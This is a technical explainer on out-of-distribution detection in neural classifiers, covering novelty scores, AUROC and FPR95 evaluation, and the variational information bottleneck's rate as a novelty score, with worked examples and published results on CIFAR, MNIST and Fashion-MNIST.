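# Information bottlenecks and contrastive regularisers for out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

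## What does it take for a classifier to flag an unfamiliar input?

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it then returns a class for every input, including inputs that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such inputs. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data, while OOD inputs come from a different source, usually one whose classes are absent from training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie, but an ordinary classifier would label it as a dish.

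Some remedies act during training. The variational information bottleneck limits how much information about an input the network keeps in its internal representation. Contrastive losses pull chosen pairs of representations together and push other pairs apart. Both are meant to make unfamiliar inputs recognisable by where their representations fall.

To flag unfamiliar inputs, a classifier must compute a novelty score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ as well as a class label. A higher score means the system treats the input as less familiar. The system flags $x$ if $s(x)$ is above a threshold and accepts it otherwise. Nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so engineers usually set the threshold using ID data alone, choosing a value that accepts a high share of them, typically 95%. Many papers use the opposite sign and report a confidence score that is higher for familiar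 inputs, which is equivalent.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A classifier can also fail on familiar inputs, for example by labelling a blurred photograph of a cat as a dog although its training set held plenty of both. Catching such errors is called misclassification detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, presented this problem alongside OOD detection and tried the same score on both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives both problems the same evaluation formula, except that the label marks wrong predictions in one case and outliers in the other. But a good detector of errors need not be a good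 detector of unfamiliar inputs. Similar probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are a useful sign of an error, but a network shown a lorry may assign a high probability to just one of them.

A classifier should still recognise a familiar class when only the conditions have changed. If it was trained on sunny photographs, it should label a cat in fog, or a drawing of a cat, as "cat". Researchers call this covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same. Semantic shift introduces new classes. Staying accurate under covariate shift is a generalisation problem, which the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) leaves outside its scope. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so an image can differ from the training data along either or both. An image of a bicycle differs along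 the semantic axis if the training set had no bicycles.

The boundary between the two kinds of shift is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests detectors on both and argues for distinguishing them, because the kind of shift affects whether it is sensible to clean up a noisy image, discard the input, or retrain the network.

Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how hard they are to spot. For a network trained on images of cats, dogs and horses, a wolf is near-OOD because it looks much like the training data, while random noise or a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark, uses near-OOD sets that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets that also differ plainly in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the near-OOD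 sets are CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and TinyImageNet, a subset of the large ImageNet collection.

*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) grades pairs of datasets by how readily an ensemble of classifiers confuses the OOD images with ID classes. This measure does not quite match how similar the images look to people. CIFAR-10 paired with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, straddles the paper's border between near and far, even though house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 classes such as horses. Paired with CIFAR-100, SVHN is clearly far.

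### Why ordinary training does this badly

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct class.

This loss depends on the input only through the probability of the correct class. If ear shape is enough to tell cats from dogs, detecting beaks or wheels does not reduce the loss, so training does not push the network to represent them. The last layer then describes a parrot only by ear features, whose values place it somewhere among the cats and dogs. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, different inputs, including unfamiliar ones, map to nearly the same internal representation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018),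 in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, call the softmax output "label-overfitted" and warn that it can show high confidence for abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary. However, networks can keep features that the loss does not require, and ordinary networks keep enough extra information for some detectors to work on them fairly well.

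The softmax also makes unfamiliar inputs hard to flag. Its probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, with no option for "none of these", so with two classes the top class always gets at least 50%. The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so a near-even split is rare in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%.

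Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) show in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that training makes this worse over time. If three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, its probability is 67%. Multiplying all three logits by five leaves the prediction unchanged, but raises the probability to 99% and shrinks the loss almost to nothing. So once the network classifies a training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the logits. Wei and colleagues found that during training on CIFAR-10, logits grew for images of house numbers as well as for CIFAR-10 images.

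They also tested the explanation by training with logits rescaled to a fixed length, while still using the top softmax probability as the score. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, fell from 49.52% to 15.65%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell only from 79.82% to 58.49%, so inflated logits seem to be a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

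### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Several scores and the bottleneck penalty depend on three quantities from information theory. A small example illustrates all three. A classifier receives photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. For every cat, it assigns 90% probability to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and for every dog the reverse.

Entropy measures how undecided a distribution $p$ is:

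$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and a 100/0 split has 0.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $p$ departs from a reference $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. The 90/10 output has a divergence of 0.53 bits from an even split, which is the even split's entropy of 1 bit minus the 90/10 output's entropy of 0.47 bits.

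Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Before anyone looks at a photograph, the classifier's output is equally likely to favour either animal, so the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Looking at the photograph reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between photograph and label is 0.53 bits. This also equals the average KL divergence from the overall label distribution (here 50/50) to the label distribution for each photograph. The variational information bottleneck applies this KL form to internal descriptions instead of labels, and its penalty for a single input, called the rate, can serve as a novelty score.

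### Six ways to compute a novelty score

Three common scores need only the classifier's output. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel, which as a novelty score becomes

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x)$$

Predictive entropy, $s_{\mathrm{ent}}(x) = H(p(\cdot \mid x))$, also depends on how probability is spread over the remaining classes. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum probability, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits. In practice the two scores tend to agree. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of the maximum probability.

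Energy goes back to the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator, and higher energy means a less familiar input. Dividing by that denominator cancels the overall level of the logits, so softmax probabilities don't reflect it. Logits of (6, 1, 1) and (11, 6, 6) both give a top probability of 98.7%, but their energies are −6.0 and −11.0. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

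One argument for the energy score is that it tracks how probable an input is under the training data, since training raises the correct logit of familiar inputs and that logit dominates the sum of exponentiated logits used to compute energy. But adding the same amount to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing its cross-entropy loss. The loss alone therefore does not determine the energy of any input, and the case for the score is mostly empirical.

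The other three scores look inside the network. An encoder is the part that turns an input into a vector, and that vector, $z$, is the input's representation. Distance scores assume that unfamiliar inputs land far from the training data in the space of representations. Lee and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely representations scatter in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

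$$s_{\mathrm{Mah}}(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The matrix rescales distance by how much the data usually vary in each direction, so a deviation of 2 adds little to the distance where the standard deviation is 2 and a lot where it is 0.5.

The formula suits classes that form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Lee and colleagues observe that such clouds would yield exactly a softmax classifier, and infer that a softmax classifier's representations "might" be Gaussian. They are right to be cautious, because classes that aren't Gaussian can also yield a softmax classifier. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested such representations for normality in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and every class failed the test.

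Their own score assumes no shape. They scale all representations to length one and take the distance from the new input to its $k$-th nearest training example:

$$s_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses this score. It sorts the same distances for a reference set of familiar inputs and sets the threshold so that a chosen small share of those distances lie above it.

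Kernel density estimation is a close relative. It places a small bump of width $h$ on each of the $n$ training representations and adds up the bumps at the new point. With Gaussian bumps, and leaving out a constant,

$$s_{\mathrm{KDE}}(x) = -\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left( -\frac{\lVert z - z_j \rVert^2}{2h^2} \right)$$

The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an input to the farthest of a fixed number of nearest neighbours, while kernel density estimation uses a fixed kernel width to measure how densely points are packed around the input.

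### How to tell whether a score works: AUROC and FPR95

Detection performance is usually summarised by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID inputs correctly accepted against the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

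For example, suppose four ID inputs have scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three OOD inputs have scores 2.5, 5 and 6. There are 12 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The OOD input with score 2.5 is above two of the ID inputs, and the other two OOD inputs are above all four. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

Only the order of the scores matters, so an overconfident classifier can still flag unfamiliar inputs. The digit classifier gave noise 91% confidence, but the noise still scored lower than real digits often enough for an AUROC of 90%.

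FPR95 uses a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. No threshold can accept exactly 95% of four ID inputs, but a threshold of 4 accepts all of them. It also accepts one of the three OOD inputs, the one at 2.5, so FPR95 is 33%.

The value of FPR95 depends on which group counts as positive. The definition above treats ID inputs as positive, as *Average of Pruning* (2023) does. If OOD inputs were positive instead, FPR95 would be the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy case, catching all three OOD inputs means also flagging the ID inputs at 3 and 4, which are 50% of the ID inputs. Swapping the positive and negative groups does not change AUROC. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) remark in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution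 detection performance* that researchers are increasingly interested in building detectors but have given comparatively little discussion to how to evaluate them.

A detector can have a high AUROC and a very poor FPR95. If 90 of 100 ID inputs score below every OOD input and the other 10 score above every one, the AUROC is 90%. But accepting 95 of the 100 requires a threshold above every OOD score, so all the OOD inputs are accepted too and FPR95 is 100%. If instead a tenth of the OOD inputs score below every ID input and the rest score above them all, the AUROC is again 90%, but FPR95 is 10%. The results differ because AUROC depends only on the share of ID-OOD pairs that are misordered, while FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs with the highest scores.

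Published results show the same gap in milder form. When Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 89.88% but caught only 32.47% of the house numbers at the 95% threshold, an FPR95 of about 68%. The two measures can also rank scores differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with energy on the same pair of datasets, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC fell from 91.89% to 90.96%.

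Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs wrongly flags about 500 ID inputs and catches at most 10 OOD ones.

These figures are lower for near-OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and used its softmax score to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 80% for tweets and 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also reports consistently low values on near-OOD images for detectors using entropy, softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance.

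### Shaping the representation and scoring it

Building a detector means choosing how to train the network and how to compute a score from it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this distinction to separate methods that change training from methods that take a trained network as given. Information bottlenecks and contrastive regularisers change training, but testing them also requires choosing a score.

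Sun and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and another with a supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which pulls representations of the same class together. They then applied two distance scores to each network. The figures are FPR95, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.94% | 29.15% |
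| SupCon | 16.52% | 11.07% |

Training with SupCon instead of cross-entropy (down a column) lowers the error by 18 to 21 points, while changing the score (along a row) lowers it by 5 to 9. This suggests that training matters more than the score. However, the SupCon network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and the cross-entropy network for 100, so some of the difference between them may come from longer training.

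Results also varied widely between test sets. Under cross-entropy, Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on three of the five datasets, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.24% against 27.97%. Its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two, with an FPR95 of 83.50% on one of them, photographs of places. When Sun and colleagues tested the SupCon network on images from CIFAR-100, a near-OOD test, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 38.83%, more than three times the average in the table.

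## How does the variational information bottleneck produce a novelty score?

In the variational information bottleneck (VIB), one quantity, the rate, serves as a penalty during training and as a novelty score afterwards.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck predates its use in deep networks. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argued in *The information bottleneck method* that compressing a signal while keeping the relevant information requires a second variable to define what is relevant. For example, a transcript of a speech recording has far lower entropy than the recording but keeps every word, so it is an excellent summary if the words are what matter but a poor one for identifying the speaker.

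In a classifier, $X$ is the input, $Y$ its class and $Z$ its representation. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over representations, $e(z \mid x)$, instead of a single vector. The objective is

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta \, I(Z;X)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. $I(Z;Y)$ is how much the representation reveals about the class, and $I(Z;X)$ is how much it reveals about the input as a whole. The weight $\beta \geq 0$ sets a price on each retained bit. If bits were free, copying the whole input would be an optimal solution, because a copy loses nothing about the class.

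Tishby and colleagues attached $\beta$ to the class term, so in their paper a large $\beta$ means little compression. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) points out that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) moved $\beta$ to the compression term in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, the paper that introduced VIB. A large $\beta$ therefore means strong compression in VIB.

### Two bounds and a loss

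Mutual information is hard to compute exactly except in special cases, such as when all the variables are discrete or jointly Gaussian. Alemi and colleagues therefore replaced both mutual information terms with bounds that a network can compute. The bounds follow from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

The information about the class can be written as

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid z)]$$

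Here $p(y \mid z)$ is the true probability of class $y$ given representation $z$. Calculating it would mean averaging over every input that could have produced $z$. VIB instead trains a decoder, a second network that outputs an approximation $q(y \mid z)$. On average, no approximation gives the correct classes a higher log-probability than the true distribution does, so

$$I(Z;Y) \geq H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid z)]$$

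The entropy $H(Y)$ depends only on the labels, so training can ignore it.

The information about the input compares each input's own distribution with $p(z)$, the average of those distributions over all inputs. This average is also intractable, and VIB substitutes a simpler distribution $m(z)$, called the marginal:

$$I(Z;X) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, m(z))\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z) \,\|\, m(z))$$

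Dropping the last divergence can only make the right-hand side larger, which leaves an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$. Putting the two bounds together and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, m(z))\big]$$

The decoder's term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, computed on a random representation. The divergence for a single input is called that input's rate. Training replaces both expectations with averages over the training set.

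### One training step

Alemi and colleagues tested an encoder with two layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder turned the 784 pixels of an image into 256 means and 256 standard deviations, which define a Gaussian distribution over representations. The decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax.

With only two dimensions, it is possible to follow a training step by hand. Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat, and the encoder outputs a mean of $\mu = (1, 0)$ and standard deviations of $\sigma = (0.5, 0.5)$. The next step is to draw a representation from this Gaussian. A plain random draw would block training, because it gives no gradient with respect to the encoder's parameters, as *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) explains. The remedy is the reparameterisation trick of *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*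 (2013), which moves the randomness into a separate noise variable:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication dimension by dimension. If the noise is $(0.4, -1.2)$, the representation is $z = (1.2, -0.6)$. Raising the first mean by 0.1 would raise the first coordinate of $z$ by 0.1, so the training algorithm can now calculate how changing the encoder would affect the decoder's output.

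The rate does not need a random draw if the marginal is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. It then has a closed form, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026) derive step by step in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2 \right)$$

The terms $-1 - \log \sigma_i^2$ come from the entropy of the encoder's Gaussian, and $\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2$ comes from the average squared distance between its samples and the centre of the marginal. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A standard deviation of 0.5 contributes 0.32 nats in each of the two dimensions, and the mean of 1 contributes 0.5, so the cat's rate is 1.14 nats.

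If the decoder gives "cat" a probability of 80%, the cross-entropy is 0.22 nats. With $\beta = 0.01$, the rate adds 0.01, for a total loss of 0.23. The rate's gradient pulls the mean towards zero and the standard deviations towards one, which on its own would give every input the same distribution. The cross-entropy's gradient opposes this, because the decoder can distinguish classes only if their representations differ. Training therefore keeps information about an input only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the rate multiplied by $\beta$.

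### The marginal as a picture of the training data

The novelty score depends on the marginal, although the derivation introduces it as a convenience. For a fixed encoder, the marginal that gives the lowest average rate is $p(z)$, the average of the encoder's distributions over the data. Tishby and colleagues state this as a lemma, and *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) proves it for neural encoders. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) describe a learned marginal geometrically, as an approximation to the centroid of the encoder's distributions for the training inputs.

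This average is much like the kernel density estimate described earlier, except that the encoder sets the width of each bump. A marginal that fits the average well is therefore a density model of the training data, in representation space rather than image space.

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) used this fact in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, where they proposed the rate of a single input as a novelty score:

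$$s_{\mathrm{rate}}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, m(z))$$

Training lowers the average rate on familiar inputs by fitting the encoder's distributions and the marginal to each other. If an unfamiliar input maps to a region where few training inputs fell, the marginal has little density there, so the rate is high.

In their 2016 experiments, Alemi and colleagues fixed the marginal at a standard normal and let the encoder adapt to it. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) suggests that, for autoencoders, such a fixed Gaussian may be a loose approximation. The average rate then exceeds the true mutual information by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z) \,\|\, m(z))$, the term that the derivation dropped.

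A poorly fitting marginal can also give unfamiliar inputs a lower rate than familiar ones. Suppose an encoder maps all cats to $(2, 0)$, all dogs to $(-2, 0)$ and an unfamiliar input to $(0, 0)$, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a standard normal marginal, cats and dogs have a rate of 2.64 nats and the unfamiliar input only 0.64, because the marginal is densest at the origin, where no training input lies. Under a marginal made of two Gaussians, one over each class, cats and dogs have a rate of 0.69 nats and the unfamiliar input about 5.4.

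In the 2018 paper, Alemi and colleagues learned the marginal from the data as a mixture of 200 Gaussians in a three-dimensional representation space. A mixture is more flexible, but the rate then has no closed formula, so the score is an average over random draws from the encoder.

VIB gives a second score, the entropy of the decoder's class probabilities, which can disagree with the rate. Alemi and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Some pictures had a low rate because they resembled the training data, but a high entropy because the decoder split its probability between two classes. One picture of a handbag had a low entropy because the classifier was almost certain of its class, but a high rate, apparently because of the bag's unusually long handle.

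The handbag also shows that a high rate can identify an odd example of a known class. Alemi and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of the model on a set of images that included upside-down pictures as unfamiliar inputs. Only five of the ten images with the highest rates were upside down. The other five were two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers, two unusual coats, and a sandal that the model misclassified as a sneaker.

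### The gap in the argument

Suppose a familiar input has a mean of $(1, 0)$ and two unfamiliar inputs have means of $(5, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.1)$. All the standard deviations are 0.5, and the marginal is a standard normal.

| Input | Mean | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (1, 0) | 1.14 nats |
| Unfamiliar, far from the training data | (5, 0) | 13.14 nats |
| Unfamiliar, among the training data | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.96 nats |

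The input at $(5, 0)$ is easy to flag. The one at $(0.8, 0.1)$ is closer to the centre of the marginal than the familiar input is, so its rate is lower, and any threshold that accepts the familiar input will also accept it.

The VIB loss does not prevent unfamiliar inputs from having a small rate. It makes the rate small on training inputs, and no term makes it large on any others. The marginal density must integrate to one over the space of representations, so more density in one region means less elsewhere. This does not force unfamiliar inputs to have a large rate, because the encoder can map any number of different inputs to the same dense region, and the loss does not change if some of them are unfamiliar.

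The bottleneck may even encourage such overlaps, and with them feature collapse, because the rate term penalises the encoder for keeping details that are not needed to classify the known classes. Cross-entropy alone does not encourage the encoder to learn these details, but it does not penalise keeping them.

The rate also combines how far a representation lies from the centre with how precise it is. The rate is zero when the encoder outputs the standard normal itself, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because this output retains nothing about the input. If an unfamiliar image triggers none of the features that the encoder relies on, and the encoder outputs this distribution, the image gets the lowest possible novelty score. A representation with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 has a rate of 3.62 nats, more than three times that of the familiar input in the table.

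*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) designs a bottleneck specifically for detection. Its features keep information about whether an input is ID or OOD, instead of information about its class. Building them requires assuming a distribution for the OOD inputs. VIB makes no such assumption, so it doesn't guarantee where the encoder will place OOD inputs in latent space. Whether the rate works as a novelty score therefore depends on how trained encoders treat unfamiliar inputs, which only experiments can show.

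### What happens when β is too small or too large

As $\beta$ approaches zero, noise in the representation only makes decoding harder, so training removes it. Alemi and colleagues observed that the encoder's variance shrinks towards zero and the network becomes nearly deterministic. The rate then grows without limit, because it contains $-\log \sigma_i^2$. In two dimensions, an input at the exact centre of a standard normal marginal has a rate of 12.8 nats if its standard deviations are 0.001. Moving its mean to $(1, 0)$ would add only 0.5 nats. Small differences in noise level between inputs can therefore outweigh differences in position. At $\beta = 0$, training does not update a learned marginal, because the marginal appears only in the rate.

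Alemi and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet by training VIB on features from an existing network. At $\beta = 0$, the representation contained more than 10,000 bits about each image and accuracy was 78.87%. At $\beta = 0.01$, it contained about 45 bits and accuracy was 80.12%, close to the original network's 80.4%. Identifying one of a thousand classes takes about 10 bits, so even the compressed representation could encode other details.

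If $\beta$ is too large, the encoder minimises the loss by ignoring the input and outputting the marginal for every image. Every rate is then zero, so no threshold on the rate can separate novel images from familiar ones. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) shows that a badly chosen $\beta$ can make this empty representation the best solution to the objective, not just a poor solution where training can get stuck.

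The change can be abrupt. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) describes VIB models trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20% label noise. Accuracy jumped once the weight on the class term passed 3.25, which corresponds to a $\beta$ below about 0.31 in VIB's convention. In the 256-dimensional MNIST model of Alemi and colleagues, the error rate rose sharply when $\beta$ exceeded roughly 0.01. They connect this increase with the representation holding less than 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten classes.

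That minimum does not explain why the failure comes so early. When the image fully determines the label, each bit stored about the class adds one bit to the objective and incurs a penalty of only $\beta$ bits, so the exact objective favours storing it at any $\beta$ below 1. The approximations in VIB, or the difficulty of optimising it, probably explain the early failure. In the same paper, a network with a two-dimensional representation still predicted well at $\beta = 0.1$, so the suitable value of $\beta$ may depend on the network.

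Their best MNIST results came with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01, but they chose that range for classification. Another value might work better for detection, which can depend on details that classification does not need. Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that detection with a modified bottleneck also got worse when $\beta$ was too small or too large.

### VIB as half of Bayesian inference

A second derivation of the VIB loss helps to show what the method can guarantee. A training set contains only some of the possible inputs, and usually only one label for each. Ordinary training treats this sample as if it were complete. Bayesian inference instead keeps a probability distribution over the network's parameters and penalises it for differing from a prior, a distribution chosen in advance. One can read this as minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper bound on the error on new data that holds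 with high probability.

*VIB is Half Bayes* (Alemi, Morningstar and colleagues, 2020) applies such a bound to the labels alone. For each input, the encoder's distribution serves as the Bayesian distribution and the marginal as the prior, so the penalty is the rate. The paper keeps the plain average over the training set for the inputs. The result is the VIB loss, which guards against overfitting to the sampled labels but not to the sampled inputs.

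They illustrated this with ten points from a noisy cubic curve. Each method predicted a distribution for $y$ at each $x$. They measured the KL divergence of this prediction from the true distribution, in bits, both at the ten training inputs and over the whole range the inputs were drawn from.

| Method | At the training inputs | Over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,090 | 3,850 |
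| Bayesian network | 0.330 | 0.195 |
| VIB, best of three penalty settings | 0.763 | 1.08 |
| VIB, worst of three penalty settings | 1.85 | 1,130 |

At its best setting, VIB came close to the Bayesian network. It did not take noticeably longer than ordinary training, while sampling the Bayesian network's 2,178 parameters took eight times as long. At its worst setting, VIB was still accurate at the training inputs but made very large errors over the whole range. Every input in that range was familiar in the OOD sense, even those missing from the training set. Alemi and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can make arbitrary errors away from the observed data.

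The VIB loss therefore does not bound the true error, even for new inputs from the training source. The Bayesian reading also requires the decoder and the marginal to stay fixed, because the VIB loss omits terms of the bound that depend on them. This reading does not apply when the marginal is learned from the same training data, although learning it makes the rate a better density model.

Alemi and colleagues show how to restore a full bound by adding a penalty on a distribution over the encoder's parameters, which in its simplest form could amount to ordinary weight decay. *Fully Bayesian VIB-DeepSSM* (2023) describes the gain as capturing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right parameters, in addition to aleatoric uncertainty from noise in the data. But the full bound still concerns the average error on inputs from the training source and doesn't constrain the rate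 of inputs from anywhere else.

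## How well does the plain bottleneck detect unfamiliar inputs?

Plain VIB has detected unfamiliar inputs well on small greyscale pictures but badly on colour photographs. Its two novelty scores are the entropy of the decoder's class probabilities and the rate, and which one works better varies between tests.

### Clothing against noise, digits and flipped pictures

Alemi and colleagues ran the original test in 2018. They trained VIB on Fashion-MNIST, using the three-dimensional representation and the marginal of 200 Gaussians described earlier, and compared it with an ordinary network that had the same convolutional layers. Neither network had any other regularisation. VIB reached 92.8% accuracy and the ordinary network reached 92.9%.

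The unfamiliar images were random noise, MNIST digits, and Fashion-MNIST test images flipped vertically or horizontally. Alemi and colleagues expected the flipped images to be harder to detect than the noise or the digits, because flipping an image does not change its brightness or contrast.

They also gave the ordinary network a cheap improvement called temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This needs no retraining and never changes the predicted class, but it can change which images have the highest entropy. Alemi and colleagues used $T = 100$. At such a high temperature the class probabilities are nearly equal, and the entropy in nats is approximately

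$$H \approx \log K - \frac{1}{2T^2 K} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \big(f_c(x) - \bar{f}(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar{f}(x)$ is the mean logit. Ranking images by this entropy amounts to ranking them by how close together their logits are. Suppose one image has logits of (10, 9, 0) and another has (3, 0, 0). At the usual temperature of 1, the first image has the higher entropy, 0.84 bits against 0.53, because the network is torn between two classes. At $T = 100$ the second image has the higher entropy, because its logits are weak for every class. Weak logits are probably the better sign of an unfamiliar input.

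The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, scaled entropy | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| MNIST digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Upside-down clothing | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| Mirrored clothing | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |

The rate beats the ordinary network's unscaled entropy on all four sets, by 19.5 points on the digits. Against scaled entropy, it has a clear advantage only on the digits and loses on noise and upside-down clothing. Its 0.9-point lead on mirrored clothing disappears if the ordinary network uses scaled softmax confidence, which scores 68.9%. On upside-down clothing, however, the rate has the lower false positive rate at the 95% threshold, 34.4% against 38.5%. Alemi and colleagues add that temperature scaling also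 improved the entropy of the VIB network, but they give no figures.

The low scores on mirrored clothing are partly due to the test itself. A mirrored T-shirt is still an ordinary T-shirt, and for most classes the rates of mirrored and original pictures overlapped heavily. The exceptions were sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Nearly all shoes in Fashion-MNIST point left, so a shoe pointing right is unusual, and mirroring raised its rate markedly.

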